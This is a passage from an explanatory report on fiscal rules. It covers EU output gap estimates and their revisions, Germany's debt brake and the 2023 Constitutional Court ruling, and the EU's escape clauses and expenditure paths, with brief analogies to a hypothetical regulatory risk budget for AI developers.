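K is the stock of buildings and equipment, and A is trend productivity. L is the number of hours people would work in normal conditions. The Commission calculates L by multiplying the working-age population by the trend share of people who want to work, by trend hours per worker, and by one minus the NAWRU. The NAWRU (non-accelerating wage rate of unemployment) is the unemployment rate at which wage growth stays constant.

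The NAWRU cannot be measured directly, so the Commission's economists estimate it from actual unemployment. They use a Kalman filter, a procedure that updates its estimate as each new figure arrives, to separate the lasting trend from temporary swings. Wage data help because wage growth should slow when unemployment is above its lasting level. The most recent years are the hardest to judge because economists cannot yet see whether a rise in unemployment will reverse, as they could ten years later. During a slump, the filter attributes part of the rise to the trend.

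A long slump also reduces investment, so the capital stock, K, grows more slowly. Some of the damage is real, since people who are out of work for years lose skills. The method cannot reliably distinguish that damage from a slump that will pass.

Spain shows the size of the effect. In autumn 2007 the Commission expected a Spanish NAWRU of 8.2 per cent for 2009. By autumn 2011, after the housing crash, its estimate for the same year was 14.2 per cent. This cut the estimated share of the workforce with a job in normal conditions from 91.8 to 85.8 per cent, which by the formula lowers potential output by 4.3 per cent. Heimberger and Kapeller reran the Commission's model with both rates and found a difference of 4.4 per cent. Replacing the old rate with the new one changed Spain's output gap for 2009 from −8.9 to −4.7 per cent and raised its cyclically adjusted deficit from 6.9 to 8.9 per cent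 of GDP. The revision therefore added 2 per cent of GDP to the deficit that Spain was supposed to correct, although the 2007 figure was probably too low because it dated from the end of a housing boom.

### How much the estimates change

The classic test of output gap estimates is Orphanides and van Norden's *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001), which applied eight common methods to American data. For each quarter from 1965 to 1997, it compared the estimate each method would have produced from the data available at the time with the estimate based on data from 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps. For five of the eight methods, the original estimate had the wrong sign more than 40 per cent of the time, so it was little better than chance at telling a boom from a slump.

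Better GDP statistics would not have helped much, because most of the error came from estimating the trend at the end of the data. Adding information about inflation did not help either. *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, a later study of the Fed's own estimates, found that the revisions were still as large as the gap.

The European Commission (2007) wrote on the eve of the financial crisis that "Good times are here for the euro area". Darvas's *Mind the gap (and its revision)!* compares the Commission's spring forecasts from 2001 to 2015 and finds that it made huge revisions to the 2007 output gaps between May 2008 and May 2009. Even in calmer years, the Commission typically changed a gap by 0.5 to 1 per cent of potential output within twelve months. With a sensitivity of one half, a revision of that size moves the structural balance by 0.25 to 0.5 per cent of GDP, which can be as much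 as the full improvement the Pact required in a year.

*Real-time analysis of the revisions to the structural position of public finances* (Burriel, González-Díez and colleagues, 2021) compares the Commission's first estimate of each year's structural balance in 15 countries with its estimate in autumn 2020. For 2003 to 2007, the later figures were worse by an average of 1.29 per cent of GDP, so governments entered the crisis with weaker budgets than they thought. For 2008 to 2015, the average revision was only 0.09 per cent. Corrections to the published data on GDP, revenue and spending mattered as much as errors in potential output, so the model used to estimate potential output accounts for only part of the revisions.

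The small revision for the crisis years does not refute the charge that the Commission exaggerated structural deficits during the slump. If the Commission mistook a temporary slump for a permanent one in 2010 and still did so in 2020, comparing the two estimates would not reveal the error.

### Southern Europe after the crisis

Heimberger and Kapeller therefore used the pre-crisis path of potential output as their benchmark instead. By 2014, the Commission's estimate of potential output was 36.3 per cent below that path in Greece, 24.4 per cent below it in Ireland and 1.1 per cent below it in Germany. Across 23 countries, the loss of potential output matched the loss of actual output almost exactly. The Commission put Spain's 2014 output gap at −6.9 per cent and its cyclically adjusted deficit at 2.2 per cent of GDP. On the pre-crisis path, the gap would have been −25.2 per cent and Spain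 would have had a cyclically adjusted surplus of 7.7 per cent.

Spain's real position was most likely in between, since the old path included a housing bubble and Heimberger and Kapeller think the pre-crisis estimates were too optimistic. But the two figures for its budget differ by almost 10 per cent of GDP, and the treaty's limit is 0.5 per cent.

Critics argue that output gap estimates made both the boom and the slump worse. Before 2008, healthy structural balances gave governments no reason to restrain a boom driven by private debt. Afterwards, falling estimates of potential output increased the pressure to cut spending in the countries where unemployment was highest. The calculations show that the rules required more savings because of the revisions, but it is harder to establish whether governments cut more as a result. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had to make cuts as a condition of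 their rescue loans, and Spain repeatedly missed its targets without paying a fine.

### The dispute over "nonsense" output gaps

In 2019 Robin Brooks, chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, a financial industry lobby group, began a social media campaign against what he called nonsense output gaps. A post quoted by Econlib points out that Germany's economy had grown by 12 per cent since 2007, while Italy's had shrunk by 8 per cent. Yet the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that Germany's output was only 0.8 per cent above its potential and Italy's only 1 per cent below. In *Output gap nonsense*, the historian Adam Tooze (2019) added that the European Commission had judged Italy's economy to be running above its potential when unemployment was still close to 11 per cent. The argument had immediate consequences because Italy was then fighting the Commission over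 its budget.

Marco Buti, who headed the Commission's economics department, and several colleagues answered Brooks in *Potential output and EU fiscal surveillance*, published on VoxEU. They pointed out that an output gap compares a country's output with its own potential, so a fast-growing country and a stagnant one can have the same gap. They said Italy's productivity had been declining since before the crisis, and a larger deficit would not reverse the decline. Brooks had also cited Italy's low inflation as a sign of idle capacity, but they replied that inflation also depends on oil and import prices.

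They relied on evidence from *Output Gaps and Cyclical Indicator* (Roeger, Mc Morrow and colleagues, 2019), which combined seven signs of the business cycle, including wage growth and the use of factory capacity, into a single measure. This measure moved closely with the Commission's output gaps for Germany, Italy, Spain and Portugal from 2000 to 2018.

Buti and his colleagues were right that the comparison between Germany and Italy proves little by itself. Their statistical evidence is less convincing. Two series can rise and fall together even if one is always too high, so the match supports the Commission's timing of booms and slumps more than its view of how deep the slumps were. INET's *"Output Gap Nonsense" and the EU's Fiscal Rules*, a reply from the critics' side, objects that the defence never addressed their main complaint, that estimates of potential output fall when actual output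 falls. Bruegel's *The campaign against 'nonsense' output gaps* (2019) reports that two OECD economists tested this for three organisations and found that the Commission's estimates followed the cycle most and the OECD's own less than half as much.

The Commission's economists also said that nobody applied the estimates mechanically. Officials could depart from an implausible figure, and Spain and Slovenia had received easier targets in this way. The EU had also begun to rely more on a benchmark for spending growth, which depends on the growth rate of potential output, a much less uncertain figure than its level. But INET points out that other changes, meant to make the rules more flexible, tied the required savings directly to the size of the output gap, which made the estimate more important.

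### Arguing about the estimate

Spain could not have persuaded the rest of the EU to raise the deficit limit, but it could ask for a lower estimate of its NAWRU. In 2012 and 2013 the Commission put this at around 20 per cent, almost as high as actual unemployment. Under the formula, lowering it to 19 per cent would have raised potential output by 0.8 per cent and the permitted deficit by 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about €4 billion a year. Spain's government, with support from others, pressed for changes to the model, and in 2014 it won a compromise that slightly reduced the savings it had to make, according to INET. A new edition of *The Production Function Methodology for Calculating Potential Growth Rates & Output Gaps* (Havik, Mc Morrow and colleagues, 2014) calls the result an overhaul of the NAWRU method. Early in 2016 eight finance ministers, including those of Italy, Spain and Portugal,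 wrote to the Commission to ask for more work on the model.

Whoever controls the method for estimating the output gap therefore has much control over the limit. The Commission's economists develop the model and its software, and every member state must agree to any change. This stops one government from rewriting the method to suit itself, but it also makes flaws hard to fix, because any government that a flaw does not hurt can block the correction.

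The public could hardly follow these calculations. Austria's finance minister, Hans-Jörg Schelling, complained in 2016 that "one can no longer explain to anyone how the structural deficit is calculated". A voter can understand that a deficit of 4 per cent exceeds a limit of 3, but a dispute over the settings of a Kalman filter stays among specialists. Kapeller, Heimberger and Huber (2017) interviewed senior practitioners for *From paradigms to policies* and concluded that the model lends legitimacy to contested decisions and narrows the debate about them.

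An AI risk budget would also depend on an estimate, probably an even less certain one. If only the developers' own staff understood the method, they would have much the same power over the cap as the Commission's economists had over the structural deficit.

### What independent forecasters can fix

One remedy is to have the estimates made by people who have no budget to defend. Independent fiscal councils are official bodies that monitor fiscal policy and, in some countries, produce the forecasts. The Network of EU IFIs (2021), an association of these bodies, had 32 members. Britain created its Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010, partly because the Treasury had tended to fudge its forecasts in the 2000s, according to the IFS's *From fiscal rules to fiscal traffic lights* (2026). An independent forecaster can prevent a finance ministry from picking the convenient estimate. It would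 also have spared Gordon Brown's Treasury the suspicion it attracted by redating the economic cycle.

Independent forecasters cannot observe potential output either. *How Informative Are Real Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?* (Kangur, Kirabaeva and colleagues, 2019) found a consistent bias in the euro area estimates of IMF staff, who do not face elections, between 1994 and 2017. The staff typically estimated that economies were well below their potential, then later revised most of that gap away. This is the opposite of the error that Brooks alleged. He could reply that the first estimates were right and the later ones are wrong, and no data could settle the matter.

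Policy can also depend too much on a trusted forecast. British governments tend to leave themselves very little room under their borrowing limits, so a small change in the OBR's forecast can lead ministers to seek tax rises or spending cuts at short notice. The IFS describes a widespread perception that the forecaster's judgements now determine government policy. It proposes that, once Britain has restored its credibility with lenders, the government replace the pass-or-fail test with eight to ten indicators, each marked red, amber or green. It concedes that this might guard less well against deficit bias, since a government with one red light could point to two green ones.

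## Germany's emergency clause and the 2023 Constitutional Court ruling

Germany's debt brake also uses an estimated output gap, but its hardest test involved its emergency clause. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not borrow under a pandemic emergency and spend the money on climate policy in later years. The government then gave up about 250 billion euros of borrowing rights it had saved for later use. A year later its coalition collapsed in a dispute partly over whether to declare another emergency.

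Germany adopted the debt brake with strong majorities in 2009. Pünder attributes those majorities to decades of misuse of the investment rule that the brake replaced, in *Objects and Procedures of Budgetary Planning and Limits to Borrowing (“Debt Brake”)*. According to the Bundesbank (2019), the new limit took full effect for the federal government in 2016 and for the states in 2020.

### The limit and its exception

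Under the debt brake as it stood before 2025, the federal government could borrow up to 0.35 per cent of GDP a year after adjusting for the business cycle, and the states could borrow nothing, according to the English text of the Basic Law (Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection). For 2023, the federal allowance was 12.6 billion euros. The government added 5.5 billion because the economy was weak and 7.7 billion for loans and purchases of financial assets, which the brake does not count because the state gets an asset in return. This brought the year's limit to 25.8 billion, according to the government's bill, *Nachtragshaushaltsgesetz 2023* (Bundesregierung, 2023).

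Germany's control account works much like the Swiss compensation account, and it too has hardly mattered so far. If its shortfall exceeds 1.5 per cent of GDP, the government has to reduce it as the economy allows. The Bundesbank's *Public finances* (2024) reports that the account was 49.2 billion euros in credit at the end of 2023. Emergency borrowing stays out of the account because it has its own repayment plan.

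The emergency clause lets the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, exceed the borrowing limit after a natural disaster or in an unusual emergency. The event must be outside the state's control and do substantial harm to its finances. An ordinary recession does not qualify, and neither does a crisis that the state caused or had long been able to foresee. A majority of all members must approve the decision and adopt a plan to repay the money within an appropriate period.

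A governing coalition normally has that majority already, so the vote is not much of an obstacle. The duty to repay is not very demanding either. According to the Bundesbank's *Sound public finances, stronger investment*, repayment of the pandemic borrowing begins in 2028 and of the energy crisis borrowing in 2031. Each plan runs for 31 years, and together they cost almost 11 billion euros a year from 2031 to 2058. An earlier schedule would have started repayments before the election due in 2025, but the government postponed them. Switzerland originally allowed six years for such repayments.

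### Moving 60 billion euros into the climate fund

The Bundestag declared its first emergency on 25 March 2020 and authorised about 218 billion euros of borrowing for that year. For 2021 it authorised 180 billion, then raised the figure to 240 billion in the spring. During the year it became clear that the government would not need the extra 60 billion.

In December 2021 a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the free-market FDP took office. It wanted to spend heavily on climate policy and stay within the normal borrowing limit from 2023. The unused 60 billion euros offered a way to do both.

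On 27 January 2022 the Bundestag passed a supplementary budget for 2021, backdated to 1 January 2021. It left total borrowing at €240 billion. To free €60 billion for the Energy and Climate Fund, a special fund outside the ordinary budget, it raised expected revenue by €25 billion and cut expected spending by €35 billion, both as lump sums. The transfer increased the fund's volume from €42.7 billion to €102.7 billion.

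The fund had received the right to spend the €60 billion, but the government would borrow the money only when the fund needed it. If the fund spent €20 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, Germany would borrow €20 billion in each of those years, more than the basic limit of about €13 billion. None of that borrowing would count towards the limit, because the whole €60 billion would already have counted in 2021, when the limit did not apply.

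The government used the same method on a larger scale in October 2022, after Russia had cut off Germany's gas. It obtained authority to borrow another 200 billion euros for an energy fund that could hold down gas and electricity bills until as late as June 2024. The fund spent 30.2 billion euros in 2022 and kept the rest of its borrowing authority for later, which the government again counted as debt of the emergency year, 2022.

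According to the Bundesbank, bodies outside the ordinary budget had room for deficits of about 400 billion euros by the end of 2022, roughly thirty times the basic yearly limit. A quarter of this was a fund for the armed forces, which parliament had created earlier that year by amending the constitution. In April 2022, the Bundesbank's *Central government's debt brake* had distinguished this method from storing emergency credit for later use. The army fund needed opposition votes, which the Bundesbank thought would prevent it from becoming a precedent. The bank considered storing emergency credit more dangerous to the rule because it needed only the coalition's own votes. The economist Thiess Büttner also discussed special funds as a store for emergency loans in *Not kennt kein Gebot* (2022).

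### What the court objected to

A quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. Here, 197 of the 736 did so, all from the conservative CDU/CSU, which had led the government that obtained the 60 billion. In November 2022 the court declined to freeze the money while it considered the case. A year later it declared the supplementary budget void for three reasons, each sufficient on its own (Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023)).

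In its *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the pandemic as an emergency but required a causal link between it and the borrowing. The constitution does not state this requirement directly, so the judges derived it from the wording, which allows exceptions "for" emergencies, and from the clause's place as an exception to a general ban.

Parliament has considerable freedom in showing the link between a crisis and the borrowing. It need not prove that the borrowing was necessary or proportionate, or that it first tried higher taxes or spending cuts. The court checks only whether its reasons are plausible. But parliament must justify the borrowing in more detail the longer a crisis lasts. The coalition argued that many companies had cancelled investments during the pandemic and that public money for climate projects would revive them. By then the pandemic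 was almost two years old, and the court found this explanation insufficient. The bill did not say what the climate fund had achieved with the money it received in 2020, or why the €60 billion had gone unused. The fund also dated from 2010, and the government had settled its programmes long before the pandemic.

The required link stops a government from declaring an emergency for one purpose and spending the money on another. But the court did not rule out climate investment as a response to a slump, so the government could perhaps have met the objection with a better-argued bill.

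The court was stricter about timing. It held that parliament must declare an emergency separately for each year, and that the government must use emergency credit in the year for which parliament approved it. Any credit unused by 31 December lapses. This also applies to special funds, which the court counts together with the ordinary budget. The judges reasoned that otherwise a government could obtain far more credit authorisations than it needed in a bad year and "save them up" for years in which the limit applied again.

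This was the most damaging of the three objections. It allows parliament no discretion, so better reasons for the climate programmes would not have helped. It also applies even if the government spends the stored money on the original emergency.

The Bundestag also passed the supplementary budget too late, 27 days after the end of the year whose spending it was supposed to direct. The deadline stops a government from waiting to see how much emergency credit is left over and then reopening that year's budget to find a use for it. If the coalition had passed the bill in December, it would have met the deadline but still broken the rule against storing credit.

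Waldhoff, in *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, calls the 2023 decision the court's first authoritative interpretation of the brake. It was much less deferential than the court's 2007 ruling on the 2004 budget, partly because the legislators of 2009 had deliberately written a narrower exception than the old one for economic disturbances. The court gave this as a reason to review fully whether an emergency exists.

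An exception to an AI risk budget could create the same temptation to store unused allowance. Suppose a regulator raises the yearly cap from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent in a pandemic, so that developers can quickly release models that help to design vaccines. The developers use 0.02 of the extra 0.05 percentage points. If they could keep the other 0.03, they might use it two years later to release a riskier coding product. The German rules would cancel the 0.03 at the end of the year. But an allowance that expires gives developers a reason to use it up in December, and a rushed release is probably more dangerous than rushed spending. A regulator could avoid this by approving each emergency release separately instead of granting a general allowance.

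### A fourth emergency and a missing reserve

The ruling immediately cut the climate fund by 60 billion euros. Its reasoning also applied to the energy fund, which the ruling did not directly concern. That fund had spent 37.6 billion euros in 2023 by the end of October, largely on energy bills, using authority from 2022. The FDP-Fraktion's *Infopapier zum Nachtragshaushalt 2023 und Haushalt 2024* (2023) explained that this spending had now lost its legal basis.

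The government had not declared an emergency for 2023, because it thought the stored credit made one unnecessary. Twelve days after the ruling, it proposed declaring one for the whole year. The bill gave the energy fund 43.2 billion euros of new borrowing authority and provided 1.6 billion for areas hit by the floods of summer 2021. Together these took planned borrowing 44.8 billion over the limit. The Bundestag approved the suspension by 414 votes to 242, with nine abstentions (UNN's *Bundestag approves Germany's supplementary budget for 2023*), and passed the budget on 15 December. 2023 was the fourth year in a row without the normal limit.

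The government had already spent most of the money, so the declaration mainly moved the debt to the year of the spending. That was still an improvement, since the government had been presenting 2023 as a year of normal borrowing. But the court had described the emergency vote as a warning that makes parliament think carefully before it exceeds the limit, and a vote held two weeks before the end of the year could hardly have that effect.

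The flood money illustrates a drawback of the court's approach. Nobody doubted that the floods were a natural disaster or that rebuilding would take years. The government had set aside 16 billion euros for rebuilding in 2021, but after the ruling it had to argue that the same floods were still an emergency in 2023. The coalition had told the court that private investors also needed commitments lasting more than one year. The judges answered that parliament could renew its declaration annually, which is true but gives builders and investors less certainty.

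For 2024 the government returned to the normal limit. It ended the energy subsidies earlier than planned and made some smaller savings. The climate fund's planned deficit for 2024 hardly changed, going from 29.2 billion euros in the August draft to 28.7 billion, because the fund still had other reserves. The larger gap was in later years. According to Bundesbank figures, the draft would have left 92.9 billion euros in the climate, energy and similar funds at the end of 2024, while the adopted budget left 3.8 billion.

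After the ruling, the government could no longer store emergency credit for later years, but it could still draw on other reserves in special funds. The special funds that had counted towards the debt brake under the pre-2022 rules were due to run a combined deficit of 34.5 billion euros in 2024, more than four fifths of it in the climate fund. This deficit did not count towards the 2024 limit because the funds were drawing on reserves from earlier years.

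The stored credit had probably helped hold the coalition together. The Social Democrats and Greens wanted more public investment, while the FDP opposed both higher taxes and a looser brake. With the reserves nearly gone, they had to choose between these aims in every budget. On 6 November 2024, after months of argument over the 2025 budget, Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, the FDP leader Christian Lindner, and the coalition collapsed. Scholz had wanted to declare another emergency to pay for more aid to Ukraine, and Lindner had refused. The ruling had made a new emergency harder to justify, because the war was by then in its third year. But it was only one cause of the collapse, as the parties disagreed about much else and the economy was stagnating.

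### Whether the ruling protected the limit

Supporters of the ruling see it as proof that a court can hold a government to a borrowing limit. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *Judgement of the Federal Constitutional Court of 15 November 2023* (2025) announces a prize for the ruling as the parliamentary term's fairest "law" towards future generations. The Bundesbank also judged that the debt brake had become more binding again. The ruling blocked 250 billion euros of planned government borrowing, which few other decisions about a fiscal rule have done. By contrast, EU finance ministers never collected a fine for an excessive deficit, and the US Congress erased its PAYGO balances whenever they became inconvenient.

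The German limit had two advantages over those rules. First, the judges serve a single twelve-year term and do not need the government's support, whereas EU ministers expect to need one another's votes. Second, the opposition could start the case with a quarter of the seats. A party out of power has a good reason to enforce a limit on its rivals, even one that it will find inconvenient when it returns to office.

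Critics reply that enforcing a limit this strictly encourages politicians to change it. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's Council of Economic Experts, argues in *Lektionen für die Reform der Schuldenbremse* (2026) that the brake was too rigid because it applied in full again as soon as an emergency ended, when the economy was still weak, and because declaring the emergency again became politically harder each time. She adds that the brake addressed politicians' tendency to borrow too much but not their tendency to neglect investment.

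The limit was also tighter than needed to keep debt under control. The Bundesbank expects the economy to grow by about 2.4 per cent a year in the medium term, before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, a yearly deficit of 0.35 per cent of GDP eventually leads to debt of about 15 per cent of GDP, far below the EU's limit of 60 per cent. Borrowing for emergencies and to buy financial assets would add to this. Even so, the Bundesbank proposed raising the federal limit to 1.4 per cent of GDP in years when debt is below 60 per cent, with most of the extra borrowing reserved for investment.

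In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution to allow much more borrowing for defence and infrastructure. The ruling was probably not the main reason, though the amendment seems to support the critics. The Bundesbank reports that the government expected the army fund to run out by the end of 2027. After that, about 30 billion euros a year of defence spending would have to fit within the debt brake's limit. Without the ruling, the government might have used stored credit to postpone the decision for a few years, but this would not have paid for a lasting increase in defence spending.

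The court could not prevent the limit of 0.35 percent of GDP from being changed, but it required anyone who wanted to borrow more to openly seek a two-thirds majority in both houses. Before the ruling, a coalition with a bare majority could get around the limit through an accounting change that few voters would have noticed. The 2025 amendment needed votes from the CDU/CSU, which had brought the case against the climate fund while in opposition and now expected to lead the next government.

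## The EU's suspension of its rules in 2020 and the 2024 move to expenditure paths

The EU suspended its limits on member states' borrowing on 23 March 2020, two days before the Bundestag declared its first pandemic emergency, and reinstated them at the end of 2023. In April 2024 it adopted new rules that limit how fast each government's spending may grow. Just over a year later, ministers began granting exemptions for defence spending.

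### The general escape clause

The EU added a general escape clause to the Stability and Growth Pact in 2011. It let governments depart from their budget targets during a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole, as long as this did not endanger their finances in the medium term. Ministers first used it during the pandemic. The Pact's procedures stayed legally in force, but the Commission opened no cases over pandemic deficits.

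The clause had no end date, and it did not say what would bring the limits back. The EU extended it three times:

| Decision | Clause active until | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | No date | The pandemic recession |
| September 2020 | End of 2021 | Continuing recession and uncertainty |
| June 2021 | End of 2022 | Output still below its level before the pandemic |
| May 2022 | End of 2023 | War in Ukraine, energy prices and disrupted supply chains |

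In March 2021 the Commission proposed that the test for ending the suspension should be whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. The euro area met that test by the end of 2021. Yet in May 2022 the Commission kept the clause active for another year while forecasting growth of 2.7 per cent, which is hard to call a severe downturn. The extension was a sensible precaution because Russia might cut off Europe's gas, as it soon largely did. But the possibility of a downturn is a much looser ground for suspending the rules than the severe downturn the clause requires.

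If a suspension has no end date, somebody has to propose bringing the limits back, and there is nearly always a new reason to wait. The 2024 rules therefore limit a general suspension to one year, and ministers can renew it only a year at a time. This may not make suspensions shorter, since Germany voted on its emergencies year by year and still went without its normal limit for the same four years.

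The suspension also made the old rules harder to restore. Those rules required a country to cut the part of its debt above 60 per cent of GDP by a twentieth each year. For a country that owed 150 per cent, this meant a cut of 4.5 per cent of GDP in the first year. The preamble to the new law, in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1263* (2024), mentions pandemic debt among the reasons for changing the rules.

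Suspending an AI risk budget could have a similar effect. Developers would release models during the emergency, and hospitals and companies would start to depend on them. When the suspension ended, total risk would be above the old cap, and a regulator might find it easier to raise the cap than to withdraw the models.

### A ceiling on spending growth

The treaty's limits on deficits and debt still apply, but the EU now steers countries towards them with a yearly ceiling on the growth of each government's net expenditure. This is government spending excluding interest payments, spending that EU funds pay for, the national share of those programmes, one-off items and the extra unemployment benefits that a recession causes. The calculation also takes account of new tax measures, so a government may spend more if it raises taxes and must spend less if it cuts them.

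Suppose a government's net expenditure was 500 billion last year and its ceiling allows 3 per cent growth. It may spend 515 billion this year. If it raises taxes by 5 billion, it may spend 520 billion, and if it cuts them by 5 billion, it may spend 510 billion. If a recession costs it 20 billion in revenue, the ceiling stays at 515 billion and the deficit grows.

Like the American rules of 1990, this measure covers what a government controls and excludes the effects of the business cycle. Spending is also easier to observe than a structural balance. The Commission now uses estimates of potential output mainly once, when it sets the path.

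To set the path, the Commission carries out a debt sustainability analysis, a projection of how debt will develop under various assumptions. The basic formula is

d₁ = d₀ × (1 + i)/(1 + g) − p

where d₀ and d₁ are this year's and next year's debt as shares of GDP, i is the average interest rate on it, g is growth before adjusting for inflation, and p is the primary surplus, meaning the budget surplus before interest payments. The Commission looks for a primary balance that would put debt on a plausible downward path, or keep it below 60 per cent, for ten years after the adjustment ends. It repeats the projection with less favourable interest rates, growth and budgets. It also simulates many random shocks, and in at least 70 per cent of the simulations debt must be no higher five years after the adjustment than at its end.

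The result depends heavily on assumed growth. Take a country with debt of 100 per cent of GDP, an interest rate of 3 per cent and a primary surplus of 1 per cent. If its economy grows by 3.5 per cent a year, its debt falls to about 85 per cent of GDP in ten years. If growth is 2.7 per cent, debt falls only to about 93 per cent, and the country would need a primary surplus of 1.7 per cent every year to reach 85 per cent.

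Governments normally have four years to reach the required balance, or up to seven if they commit to reforms and investment. Each submits a plan covering four or five years, depending on the length of its parliamentary term. The plan's ceilings on spending growth become binding once ministers endorse it.

Germany distrusted tailor-made paths and insisted on minimum requirements for all member states. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Economic governance review* describes the two safeguards in the final deal, one to make sure debt falls and one to keep deficits safely below 3 per cent of GDP. Debt above 90 per cent of GDP must fall by an average of one percentage point a year, and debt between 60 and 90 per cent by an average of half a point. Governments must also keep improving their budgets until the structural deficit is no more than 1.5 per cent of GDP.

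A control account for each country records departures from its ceiling. Overshoots of up to 0.3 per cent of GDP in one year, or 0.6 per cent in total, have no consequences. This is more lenient than the Swiss compensation account. The Bundesbank points out that an EU government can make the extra spending permanent, because the next year's growth ceiling applies to what it actually spent. A government that overshoots by 0.3 per cent of GDP two years in a row can run a deficit 0.6 per cent of GDP higher from then on. Using all of this leeway would add about 2.5 per cent of GDP to Germany's debt by 2029.

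### Exemptions for defence and energy

The 2024 law also contains a national escape clause, which covers exceptional circumstances that are outside a country's control and have a major impact on its public finances. In March 2025 the European Commission proposed that governments use the clause together to rearm. They could exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028, provided the excess came from increases in defence spending, usually measured against 2021 levels.

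By late 2025 ministers had activated the clause for 16 of the 27 member states. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package* (2026) put the number at 17 in June, with Spain's request close to approval. *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia* (Di Capua, 2026) reported that Italy joined them on 9 November. At least 18 countries, two thirds of the EU, have therefore been exempted in the first real test of the new rules.

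The exemption is fairly well defined, with a cap, an end date and a requirement that the national accounts classify the spending as defence. Some of the money has clearly gone to defence, as governments said it would, since the Commission expects defence spending across the EU to rise from 1.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 2 per cent in 2027.

The exemption will still affect spending after 2028, because from 2029 the growth ceilings apply to the spending level of 2028, which the exemption will have raised. The Bundesbank also found that countries using the clause no longer have to respect the two safeguards in their plans, which can free money for purposes other than defence. This changes little for most countries, partly because the safeguards do not apply during an excessive deficit procedure. It mainly helps Germany, which had demanded the safeguards.

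In June 2026, after a conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Commission offered to widen the exemption to investments that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels. This added a second purpose to the clause about a year after ministers first used it for defence. Governments could use 0.3 per cent of GDP a year for these investments, up to 0.6 per cent in total by 2028. These amounts were meant to fit within the existing limit of 1.5 per cent, but a country that had already used all of that for defence could ask for more.

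Euractiv's *Crise énergétique* reports that after three and a half months only Italy and Greece had asked to take up the offer, because other governments feared how bond markets would react. This supports Jonung and Debrun's view that reputation can restrain borrowing when fines do not. But borrowing costs were already rising sharply, and governments may worry less about lenders when interest rates are low.

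### How Germany stretched its path

Germany's plan for 2025 to 2029 shows how much a government can gain from the choices the new rules allow. On the Commission's figures, Germany's potential output would grow by about 2.7 per cent a year including inflation. Revenue grows roughly in line with the economy, so spending could grow at the same rate without changing the underlying budget balance, but it has to grow more slowly to improve the balance. If net expenditure is about half of GDP, improving the balance by 0.46 per cent of GDP means reducing spending growth by about 0.9 percentage points.

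The table applies this approximation to the yearly improvements in the Bundesbank's analysis:

| Version of the path | Yearly improvement, % of GDP | Growth of potential output, % | Approximate spending ceiling, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 0.94 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Seven years | 0.46 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Seven years, without safeguards | 0.26 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| The same, with Germany's growth assumptions | 0.26 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

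The last step is the hardest to defend. Germany assumed that its potential output would grow by 0.9 per cent a year after inflation, against the Commission's 0.5, and that prices would rise by 2.6 per cent instead of 2.2. A transitional provision allows governments to smooth their growth estimates, and the government said its new measures would increase investment. But the Bundesbank could find no comparable growth estimate as high, and the government's own budget plan assumed growth of 0.5 per cent.

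Germany also left most of the savings to the next government. The rules generally call for adjustment in equal steps each year, but the German plan lets spending grow quickly through 2026. If Germany uses all the room in its plan and the defence exemption, its deficit could temporarily reach about 6 per cent of GDP and its debt 80 per cent by 2029 without breaking the EU rules. On the Commission's original figures, even with the defence exemption, the deficit would have peaked at around 3.5 per cent and debt reached about 70 per cent.

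König and Quitzau had this kind of bargaining in mind when they criticised the reform. Each path is now partly the result of negotiations between one government and the Commission, which acts as technical examiner, negotiating partner and guardian of the rules all at once. They doubt that it can be strict with a country like France, which by their figures complied with EU fiscal rules only about 25 per cent of the time from 1998 to 2025. (Sweden and Luxembourg managed about 90 per cent.)

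Defenders of country-specific paths reply that a uniform rule had already failed. A highly indebted country was never going to reduce its debt by 4.5 per cent of GDP a year, and a government may take a plan more seriously if it helped to write it. This is a good argument for giving countries different paths, but a weaker one for letting a government supply its own growth forecast.

New governments can also submit revised plans, as those of Ireland and the Netherlands did in 2026. Voters would have reason to complain if a defeated government's plan bound its successor for years, and ministers must approve the replacement. Still, a government can schedule savings for after an election, knowing that the next one may ask for a new plan. Germany will need a new plan for the years from 2030 at the latest. In *How the debt brake could be developed further*, the Bundesbank expects this to require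 cutting the structural deficit by about half a per cent of GDP every year until 2036.

### Compliance in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Commission published its verdicts on the 2027 budget plans of 17 euro countries, which EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) lists:

| Verdict | Countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Slovakia |
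| At risk of non-compliance | Finland, Germany |
| At risk of material non-compliance | Croatia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Slovenia |
| No verdict until it has a new path | Bulgaria |

A year earlier, only Malta and the Netherlands had been in the worst category. The Netherlands and Luxembourg have debts well below 60 per cent of GDP, while France and Italy owe more than 100 per cent. The verdicts make sense as comparisons of each country's spending with its own path, but they are a poor guide to which countries' finances are in trouble.

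Belgium had not yet submitted a full budget, so the Commission looked only at its spending growth. The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) reports that net expenditure was due to grow by 2.2 per cent in 2026, under a ceiling of 2.5. The forecast for 2027 was 3.1 per cent, which is 0.6 points too high, an excess equal to roughly 0.3 per cent of GDP. Belgium still complied because its defence exemption allows 0.7 per cent of GDP. Yet the Commission expects that without new policies Belgium and France will both have deficits of 5.7 per cent of GDP in 2028, the highest in the euro area.

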